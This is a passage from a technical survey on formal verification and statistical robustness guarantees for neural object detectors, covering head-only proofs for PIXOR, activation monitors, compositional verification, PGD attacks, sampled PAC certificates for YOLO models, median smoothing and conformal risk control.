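### A head-only guarantee for a car detector

*Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) applies this approach to PIXOR, which detects cars in laser-scanner data and draws boxes around them as seen from above. Cheng keeps the backbone fixed and designs a separate head for the critical area, 30 × 30 metres in front of the vehicle. During training, Cheng computes interval bounds starting three layers before the output, where every feature may change by up to ξ. The training error is zero only if the resulting output bounds stay on the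 correct side of the confidence threshold and within a fixed tolerance of the labelled box.

Once the error is zero for a scene, the guarantee holds for any other input whose features differ from that scene's by at most ξ. Cheng tried ξ = 0.001 and found that some models met the condition without further training. But the experiment does not relate 0.001 to any change in the laser data, so it does not show which scenes the guarantee covers. In the two-pixel example, a feature change of 0.001 corresponds to a change of only 0.000005 in each pixel.

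Ordinary NMS can also undo the guarantee by deleting the guaranteed box in favour of a higher-scoring neighbour. In the critical area, Cheng therefore replaced it with a step called non-max-inclusion, which draws one large box around all the overlapping boxes, of which a single car can have up to 20. The large box may be 60% wider and 30% longer than the highest-scoring box. If the highest-scoring box matched the car exactly, the large box would have an IoU of only 0.48 with the car, so it would fail at a threshold of 0.5 even though it contains the whole car. This is the safer kind of error for collision avoidance, but oversized boxes leave less room to drive.

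### Assuming the features and monitoring them

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a general method for verifying a system in parts. In the form given by *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), one proof shows that a component satisfies a property $P$ whenever an assumption $A$ holds, and a second proof shows that another component guarantees $A$. Together, the two proofs establish $P$. Here the first component is the head, and $A$ states that the features stay in a given set, which the backbone must guarantee.

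In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) replaced the backbone's guarantee with a check during operation. They studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. The network is a standby system, not an object detector, but it is similarly hard to specify. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as constraints on pixels, just as nobody can describe a pedestrian that way.

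The method first uses human-labelled training images to train a small classifier that predicts, from the features in a late layer, whether the road bends right. It requires this classifier to be correct on every training image and assumes that it is correct on all other images too.

Next, they needed a set of feature values, so they recorded the lowest and highest value that each neuron took on the training data. Allowing every possible value would have been sound but far too cautious. Propagating bounds from all possible images is also sound, but according to Cheng and colleagues it always leads to counterexamples unlike anything a camera would record, such as images without texture. The recorded intervals were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. If two neurons both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than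 0.1, this rules out 81% of the pairs of values that the intervals alone would allow.

The proof covers only the layers after the features. A solver searches the recorded set for a point where the test outputs "bends right" and the driving output is unsafe. If there is none, the property holds for every image whose features lie in the set, provided the test is correct. A runtime monitor compares the features of each new image with the recorded ranges and raises an alarm when they fall outside, because the proof doesn't apply to that image.

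Cheng and colleagues used data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on at such bends, and they suspect that the network itself is the main reason. The proof rules out only a gross error, since driving straight on would also be dangerous on a sharp bend.

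Cheng and colleagues report no measured error rate for the learned test. They write γ for the probability that an image shows a right bend but the test misses it. Their guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network's output is safe on any training images that the test misses. Because γ is a share of all images, it can be small even when the test misses many right bends. If 5% of images show a right bend and γ is 1%, the guarantee holds with probability 99%, but the test misses a fifth of the bends.

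The test failed for some properties. For example, it did little better than chance at telling whether there was traffic in the adjacent lanes. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to late layers discarding information that the output doesn't need. A detector's late layers should keep information about the objects it reports, but not necessarily about the weather or the bend of the road.

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* replaces the labelled images with text. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and descriptions in a common space, and learns a map from the classifier's features into that space. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses such a map at runtime to score an image against several concepts. If the map is wrong, the property applies to the wrong images, just as it does when the learned test is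 wrong.

The assume-guarantee method has a deeper weakness with missed objects, as the two-pixel example shows. A car's monitor has to accept streets without pedestrians, so its range for $z_1$ must extend down to 0. The proof then needs a learned test, such as "$z_1$ is at least 1", to identify the images with pedestrians. In the altered photograph, $z_1$ is 0.4, so the monitor raises no alarm, and both the test and the head miss the pedestrian. All three use the same features, so one error in the backbone affects them all.

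### How much a monitor catches

Monitors can still catch some errors. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons in a late layer were on or off for each correctly classified training image. During operation, their monitor raises an alarm if the pattern for a new image differs from every stored pattern by more than a chosen number of neurons. They tested it on the stop-sign class of a traffic-sign classifier, using a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons:

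| Neurons allowed to differ | Images with an alarm | Share of alarms on misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The percentages are consistent with a test on 240 images, with 79 alarms in the first row and 11 in the last. If so, 8 of the 79 alarms and 6 of the 11 were for real errors. Allowing three neurons to differ removed most of the false alarms, but it also missed at least two errors that the strictest setting caught.

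The 2018 paper suggests applying the method to YOLO, where each grid cell makes its own predictions. False alarms would add up across cells. If each of YOLOv2's 169 cells independently raised a false alarm on 1% of images, 82% of images would have at least one.

A monitor that supports a proof must also check exactly the set that the proof assumed. On/off patterns aren't enough, because "on" allows any positive value. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a variant that stores limits for selected neurons and raises an alarm only if more than a certain number are outside them. This monitor can accept inputs that aren't covered by a proof that assumed all neurons were within their limits. In the two-pixel example with the original ranges, only $z_1$ is out of range, so a monitor that tolerates one such neuron would raise no alarm.

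The assumption can also come from the rest of the system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave out the whole vision network and compute the weakest condition on its outputs that keeps the system safe. They tried this on an autonomous aeroplane. The method gives developers a requirement to test or monitor the network against, but it doesn't prove that the network meets it.

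### Proving the assumption

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, prove the assumption instead of monitoring it. Their tool, CoVeNN, splits a network into consecutive pieces and runs an ordinary verifier on each. The range it proves for one piece's output becomes the input range for the next.

One CoVeNN example has two neurons at the cut. The first bounds, −5 to 5 and −10 to 10, are too loose to prove the property on the second piece. Sampled values fall within −2 to 2 and −4 to 4, but samples may miss extreme values. CoVeNN therefore tries to prove ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. If the verifier can't prove these, the bounds it computes still show that −4 to 4 and −7 to 7 are valid, and these are tight enough to complete the proof.

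Duong and colleagues tested 140 robustness properties on seven networks, allowing up to an hour per property on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. CoVeNN, which cuts a network into pieces, proved 95 of the properties when it used the verifier NeuralSAT on the pieces. NeuralSAT alone proved 14, and α,β-CROWN alone proved 11. On a classifier with 110 layers and about a million neurons, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties by cutting the network into three pieces, while neither verifier alone proved any.

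None of the seven networks is a detector, and a detector's high resolution would be a further obstacle. Just before its last layer, YOLOv2 has 13 × 13 × 1,024 = 173,056 features, about eight times as many values as its output. A table linking them all to the pixels would take 359 gigabytes, compared with 44 for the output. A verifier could process the features in batches, but giving each feature a separate interval at each cut would still lose the relationships between features. Cutting networks into pieces has so far helped verifiers handle greater depth, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a full-size detector.

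### Classifying a sign that is already cropped

Many systems use a detector to find an object and a second network to classify it. Verifying only the second network avoids bounding boxes, NMS and large images. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark tests this approach on small colour images of German road signs in 43 classes.

Its three networks are binarised, which means that they restrict weights, neuron values or both to −1 and 1 to save memory and energy. They take images 30, 48 or 64 pixels wide and have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. For each network, the benchmark uses three images and five sizes of change, from 1 to 15, apparently in brightness levels out of 255. That makes 45 queries, with a limit of eight minutes each. Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026:

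| Tool | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 44 |

*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the highest number of solved queries in 2023 was also 36. A counterexample found under a small limit on changes to an image also counts under any larger limit for that image, so the nine undecided queries probably have small limits.

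The counterexamples show that these classifiers are fragile, even though two of them are over 95% accurate on German signs. The lack of proofs is probably also due to neurons that round their values to −1 or 1. The output of such a neuron jumps at zero, and as with NMS, the bounds near a jump stay loose however narrow the input range is. Size alone doesn't explain the lack of proofs, since α,β-CROWN proved most of the properties for the larger CIFAR-100 classifiers.

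Even 45 proofs out of 45 would not show that a car finds the signs. The classifier never receives a stop sign that the detector misses. If the detector crops a piece of hedge by mistake, this classifier still labels it as one of 43 signs, because it has no class for "not a sign". A crop that is off by a few pixels is also a problem, because it moves the border between the red and white parts of a sign, which can change pixels there by far more than 15 levels.

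Exact bounds on the box could connect the two stages. If a verifier showed that each edge of the box stays within two pixels of its true position, and the system rounds edges to whole pixels, each edge could take five positions, giving 5^4 = 625 possible crops. The classifier would need a proof for each crop. At eight minutes per crop, that would take up to 83 hours for one sign. Each proof would also have to allow for the pixel changes that moved the box.

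### When a partial proof is worth the effort

A proof about the head is most useful when developers often retrain the head but keep the backbone, because they can repeat the proof after every change. If the verifier finds a counterexample, developers still have to look for an image that produces those features, since there may be none. A system that relies on a monitor also needs a safe response to alarms, such as slowing down or switching to another sensor, because an alarm means the guarantee no longer applies.

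Checking one box's scores is a useful first step for a detector small enough to verify from pixels. If the box can lose its correct class or fall below the confidence threshold, the verifier doesn't need to calculate its overlap, though another box may still detect the object.

Verifying a crop classifier is most useful when something else locates the object, such as a map of road signs. It can also be worthwhile when a wrong label is much more dangerous than a missed object. The highway system in the 2018 monitoring study has an even better candidate for verification, a network that uses the detected boxes and lane markings to identify the car ahead. Its input is a short list of numbers instead of an image, so a verifier could cover realistic ranges of all of them. However, the network's output would still be wrong if the detector had missed that car.

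## Testing and statistical guarantees for full-size detectors

Formal verifiers run out of memory on an unmodified YOLO at 640 × 640 pixels, or return bounds too loose to prove anything. The detector can process an image in a fraction of a second, so people can test it on thousands of altered images instead. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they chose those images.

### Attacks

An attack searches the perturbation set for an image that makes the detector fail. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect a score, then shifts every value slightly in the harmful direction. It moves any value that has left the perturbation set back to the edge and repeats these steps. Anyone can confirm a failure by running the detector on the image the attack found, but a failed search doesn't prove that the detector is robust, because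 the search may have missed a counterexample.

Aubard and colleagues used the PGD attack built into α,β-CROWN to estimate how much noise their sonar detector tolerates. In one test, every pixel value could change by up to a fraction ε of itself. They started with ε between 0 and 0.08 and attacked at the midpoint. If the attack succeeded, they searched the lower half of the range next. If it found nothing within two minutes, they searched the upper half. Five rounds narrowed the range to a width of 0.0025. A second test let the attack darken pixels in randomly chosen rows, to imitate the black lines that appear in sonar images when waves lift the sensor out of the water.

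In the first test, the median detection failed at an ε of about 0.007. In the second, it failed once the attack could darken the rows by 4.6%. After retraining on the counterexamples, the medians rose to 0.014 and 6.4%. These figures can overstate the detector's tolerance, because a stronger attack might break the same detections with smaller changes.

The improvement is also hard to interpret. The procedure attacks only boxes that the detector returns for the original image, and retraining reduced their number. On clean sonar images, the detector retrained for the first test found 54% of the labelled boxes, down from 82%, while its false boxes fell from 76 to 15. Retraining may have mainly removed weak detections, which would raise the median even if no remaining box had become more robust.

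### Sampling a range for the outputs

Random sampling can support a claim that a detector is robust to noise, though the claim is weaker than a proof. A PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee bounds the share of noisy images on which the detector fails by α, with confidence 1 − β. It needs α because the detector may still fail on some noisy images, and β because the samples used to establish the guarantee may be unrepresentative.

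Liu and colleagues obtain such a guarantee for one object at a time. They add random noise to 30,000 copies of the photograph and record the largest deviation $v_j$ of each output number $j$ from its original value. They then use another 5,000 noisy copies to find a single factor $c$, the smallest number for which no output $j$ deviates by more than $c\,v_j$ in these new copies. The estimated range $Z$ extends $c\,v_j$ on either side of each original output. For example, suppose two outputs have recorded deviations of 0.1 and 4, and their largest deviations in the new copies are 0.12 and 3. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.75, so $c$ is 1.2 and the ranges become ±0.12 and ±4.8.

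The number of samples needed for the second step is

$$N \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\beta)}{\alpha} + 2d + \frac{2d\ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

where $d$ is the number of unknowns to estimate. Here $c$ is the only unknown, so $d = 1$. With α = β = 0.0099, the three terms are 932.4, 2 and 1,072.4, which makes 2,007 samples. Liu and colleagues use 5,000. If they had estimated a separate limit for each of the roughly two million outputs, the formula would have required about a billion.

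Such formulas use simple probability. If a factor is so small that more than 1% of noisy images fall outside its range, the chance that 5,000 random images all fall inside is below 0.99^5,000, or about 10^−22.

The next step checks NMS over the whole of $Z$, without sampling, by looking for a box that no bad box can delete. If the object is still detected after NMS for every output in $Z$, and $Z$ contains the outputs for at least 99% of noisy images, the detector finds the object in at least 99% of those images.

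### Refining the range

If the solver finds an output $y$ in $Z$ for which the object is lost, Liu and colleagues have to estimate how close the network's outputs can get to $y$. The distance from $y$ to the nearest sampled output is a poor estimate, because the output space has so many dimensions that even an output the network can produce is usually far from every sample.

To correct for this, they measure how far apart reachable outputs are. For each of 3,000 sampled outputs, they compute the distances to ten others and divide the smallest distance by the difference between the largest and the smallest. The highest of these 3,000 ratios is $C$. They then draw 2,000 new samples. If $B$ is the distance from $y$ to the nearest of these and $A$ the distance to the farthest, the estimate is

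$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{B - C(A-B)}{1+2C}\right).$$

Suppose $C$ is 2. If the nearest sample is 10 away from $y$ and the farthest is 11 away, the estimate is (10 − 2)/5 = 1.6, and the method removes a ball of that radius around $y$ from $Z$. If the nearest and farthest distances are instead 4 and 6, the estimate is 0, because $y$ is no farther from the samples than reachable outputs are from one another.

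Each round of refinement weakens both parts of the guarantee by about one percentage point, so Liu and colleagues allow only one round. With 37,000 samples per object (30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000), they can guarantee with 98% confidence that the failure probability is at most 2%. For an image with five objects, the risks add up to a probability of at most 10% that noise makes the detector lose any of them, with 90% confidence. A 2% failure rate is high for video. At that rate, a detector processing 30 frames a second would lose the object every 1.7 seconds on average, if the noise in each frame is independent.

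A much simpler test gives the same guarantee for one object. If the whole detector, including NMS, finds the object in all of 194 noisy images, the failure probability is at most 2% with 98% confidence, because 0.98^194 is just below 0.02. Liu and colleagues say an older sampling method would need over 11 million samples, but that figure comes from treating 25,200 candidate boxes as separate unknowns.

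With an output range, the same samples can also be used to check several properties, such as the absence of false boxes, at several thresholds. The certificate is also stricter than the simple test because NMS has to keep the object for every combination of outputs in the range, including combinations that no sample produced.

### Results for YOLOv3 to YOLO11

Liu and colleagues tested medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 COCO photographs with 527 labelled objects. They randomly changed each colour value by up to 1/255 or 2/255, which is one or two brightness levels. They evaluated the certificates on a further million noisy images per object.

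The table shows four of the eight models at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The object counts follow from the percentages Liu and colleagues report, and the times are apparently per object.

| Detector, noise | Time | Objects certified | Certified but not robust in the million-image test | Mean gap to the attack's IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, 1/255 | 109 s | 360 | 2 | 0.52 |
| YOLOv3, 2/255 | 105 s | 313 | 0 | 0.48 |
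| YOLOv5x, 1/255 | 132 s | 368 | 1 | 0.48 |
| YOLOv5x, 2/255 | 128 s | 338 | 1 | 0.52 |
| YOLOv8x, 1/255 | 132 s | 366 | 0 | 0.49 |
| YOLOv8x, 2/255 | 129 s | 333 | 1 | 0.51 |
| YOLO11x, 1/255 | 147 s | 374 | 4 | 0.49 |
| YOLO11x, 2/255 | 142 s | 325 | 2 | 0.50 |

Across all eight models, times range from 43 to 147 seconds on a server with eight graphics cards. The false positive rate, the share of non-robust objects that received a certificate, is between 0% and 3%. These certificates may still be correct if a single failure in a million images was enough to count an object as non-robust, because a certificate allows failures on 2% of images.

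The method also failed to certify 3% to 15% of the objects that were robust in the million-image test, so its "unsafe" verdict is not a counterexample. Between 137 and 183 objects per model were not robust, and doubling the noise added at most 17 to that count. The detectors probably miss or misplace most of these objects even in the original photographs.

The last column compares the certified IoU with the lowest IoU found by a 20-step PGD attack. Liu and colleagues interpret a smaller gap as a tighter bound, and their gaps are smaller than those of the older sampling method in every case. But the attack evidently found IoUs below the certified values, which would be impossible if those values were true worst-case bounds. The older method's bound is essentially the lowest IoU among a million random images, and it differs from the attack's result by 0.47 to 0.62 on average. Random noise rarely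 lowers the IoU more than a deliberate attack does, so the attack's IoU must average around 0.5 or less. IoU can't be negative, so the certified values can't all be another 0.5 below that. For many objects, the attack must therefore have found an allowed image with a much lower IoU than the certified one.

### The dispute over soundness

Brückner and colleagues are right to call these certificates unsound by the standard of formal verification, but Liu and colleagues do not claim to rule out counterexamples. They define a safe detector only in terms of a probability, under a noise distribution that the user chooses. They aim at sensor noise rather than worst-case attacks, and argue that requiring robustness to every possible change often makes a network much less accurate. Their wording can still be read as a stronger claim, because they define an object's disappearance as the existence of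 any bad input in the perturbation set, while a "safe" verdict rules out only frequent bad inputs. For small networks, they describe a variant that replaces the sampled distance with a proven bound, and they call it sound. Brückner and colleagues disagree, calling the certificates unsound even for small models.

The guarantee holds for any noise distribution that yields independent samples, so the user has to decide which one matches the camera. In a test on ten photographs, Liu and colleagues also used Gaussian noise and noise that changes 5% of the values by the full amount, and every detection they certified passed. Users could also sample combinations of brightness, blur and haze without needing more samples, whereas a verifier that splits parameter ranges needs many more pieces for each added parameter.

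### Why rare random failures leave room for an attack

A 640 × 640 colour image has 1,228,800 values. Suppose the confidence score responds to all of them equally strongly, so that changing any value by ε raises or lowers the score by $k$. An attacker can shift every value in the harmful direction and lower the score by 1,228,800$k$. Random changes mostly cancel out. If each change is equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε, the standard deviation of their combined effect is

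$$k\sqrt{1{,}228{,}800/3} = 640k.$$

The attack can change the score by 1,920 times the standard deviation that random noise causes. If random noise makes the detector lose the object in 2% of images, the score normally lies about 2.05 standard deviations above the confidence threshold. An attacker can lower the score to the threshold with 2.05/1,920, or about 0.1%, of the permitted change. Even if random noise caused only one failure in a billion images, the score would lie six standard deviations above the threshold, and the attacker would need 0.3% of the permitted change.

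Taking more samples hardly helps, because reducing the guaranteed failure rate from 2% to 0.002% requires about a thousand times as many samples but only doubles the corresponding distance to the threshold. Real detectors are not this simple, and the attacker's advantage shrinks if the score depends on fewer values. If only 1% of the values matter, the advantage is still a factor of 192.

### Smoothing the detector

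Random samples can support a worst-case guarantee if the detector is modified. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing, which makes 2,000 copies of the image, adds strong Gaussian noise to each, runs the detector on every copy and returns the median of each box coordinate. An attacker who alters the image only shifts the centre of the distribution of noisy copies. If the shift is small relative to the noise, the old and new distributions overlap so much that the median cannot move far.

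The guarantee limits the ℓ2 size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and ε the largest permitted ℓ2 size. The new median then lies between two percentiles of the outputs for the original image,

$$\Phi(-ε/σ) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(ε/σ),$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Chiang and colleagues use σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44 and the limits are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles.

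Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and high, the smoothed detector finds it exactly, and these percentiles are 5 pixels to either side of the median for each edge. No permitted change can then move any edge by more than 5 pixels, so the lowest possible IoU is 0.81, which occurs when the predicted box shrinks to 90 pixels wide and high.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing works for any classifier without modification, because the argument uses only the classifier's outputs. Detectors pose an additional problem because the 2,000 lists of boxes differ in length and order. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by class and by position on a 3 × 3 grid, sort each group by location, and pad short lists with infinite values. If the boxes don't line up, one coordinate mixes the positions of different objects, and the percentiles spread apart. Another network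 removes most of the noise before the detector runs, because YOLOv3 did not train on such noisy images.

The table gives the results for YOLOv3 on COCO. Average precision combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of objects found. The certified figure is a lower limit on average precision under any permitted attack.

| Version of YOLOv3 | Average precision | Certified average precision |
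|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.7% | none |
| Smoothed, all steps | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| Smoothed, without grouping | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| Smoothed, without noise removal | 9.5% | 0.4% |

The certified figure is low partly because the bounds are loose. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%, although other changes to the images might have reduced that share more.

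The permitted change is also small. In a 640 × 640 image, a change with an ℓ2 size of 0.36, spread evenly over all values, alters each by about a twelfth of a brightness level. A change of one full level in every value has an ℓ2 size of 4.3.

Liu and colleagues estimate that smoothing could need 3.9 billion samples. They assume that the permitted change is six times the standard deviation of the noise, which puts the relevant percentile at about one in a billion. Stronger noise needs fewer samples but lowers accuracy.

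Even 2,000 runs per image are too many for live video. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for certification almost tenfold by replacing most of the sampling with a calculation on class probabilities, but it tests only classifiers. *FS-IQA* (2025) applies median smoothing to networks that rate image quality. It adds the noise to the features instead of the image, so only the last part of the network has to run repeatedly.

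Huang and colleagues extended median smoothing to cars that turn or move. Turning or moving a car changes far more pixels than a small ℓ2 limit allows. They apply the percentile formula at a series of angles or distances, spaced closely enough that any position in between differs only slightly from the nearest one. They add noise of different strengths to the camera and laser data.

*ObjectSeeker* (2022) also modifies the detector, to protect it against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector on copies of the image in which a mask covers everything on one side of a vertical or horizontal line. Some of the masks cover the whole patch, so the detector can still find the object in what remains. A separate procedure then identifies the objects that no patch of the permitted kind can hide.

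### Average error on new images

All these guarantees concern altered versions of one photograph. Conformal risk control instead limits the average error on new photographs. Andéol and colleagues adapted it to detectors. It requires $n$ annotated calibration images that played no part in training, and a loss between 0 and 1 that measures the error on each image. The method then chooses the smallest setting λ, such as a margin around each box, for which

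$$\frac{L_1(λ) + \dots + L_n(λ) + 1}{n+1} \le α.$$

$L_i(λ)$ is the loss on calibration image $i$, and the added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next image. The expected loss on that image is then at most α, if the image comes from the same source as the calibration images.

Suppose there are 99 calibration images, α is 0.1, and the loss for an image is 1 if any object extends beyond its enlarged box and 0 otherwise. The losses can total at most 9. If a margin of 7 pixels leaves ten images with such an object and a margin of 8 pixels leaves nine, the method adds 8 pixels to every side of each box. The probability that any object in the next image extends beyond its enlarged box is then at most 10%.

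A detector needs three such settings: the confidence threshold, the margin, and the number of classes listed for each box. The threshold is set first because it determines which boxes the other two settings apply to. If the error limits for position and class are 5% each, the probability of an error in either is at most 10%. The method starts from the boxes left after NMS, works with almost any detector, and needs only one run over the calibration images.

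The loss must never rise as the detector returns more boxes, larger boxes or longer lists of classes, so this approach can't limit false boxes. One of the losses that Andéol and colleagues propose for the threshold depends only on whether there are at least as many boxes as objects, so a false box can make up for a missed car.

The guarantee is also an average over images. If 5% of the images show night scenes, a detector could fail on every one of them and still meet a 5% limit on failures. Andéol and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions. The limit no longer applies if the images change, for example because of a new camera, the first snowfall or an attack.

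The table compares what each method covers.

| Method | Detector | Images covered | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack (Aubard and colleagues) | Unmodified | A perturbation set around one image | A success proves that the detector can fail; a failed search proves nothing |
| Sampled output range (Liu and colleagues) | Unmodified | One photograph with random noise from a chosen distribution | The detector finds the object in at least 98% of noisy images, with 98% confidence |
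| Median smoothing (Chiang and colleagues) | Smoothed, with 2,000 runs per image | Any change to one photograph up to an ℓ2 size of 0.36 | Each box coordinate stays within computed limits, each with 99.999% confidence |
| Masking (*ObjectSeeker*) | Wrapped, with one run per masked copy | One photograph with any patch of the permitted kind | The patch cannot hide the certified objects |
| Conformal risk control (Andéol and colleagues) | Unmodified network with an adjusted threshold, larger boxes and lists of classes | New images from the same source as the calibration set | The average loss stays below a chosen level |
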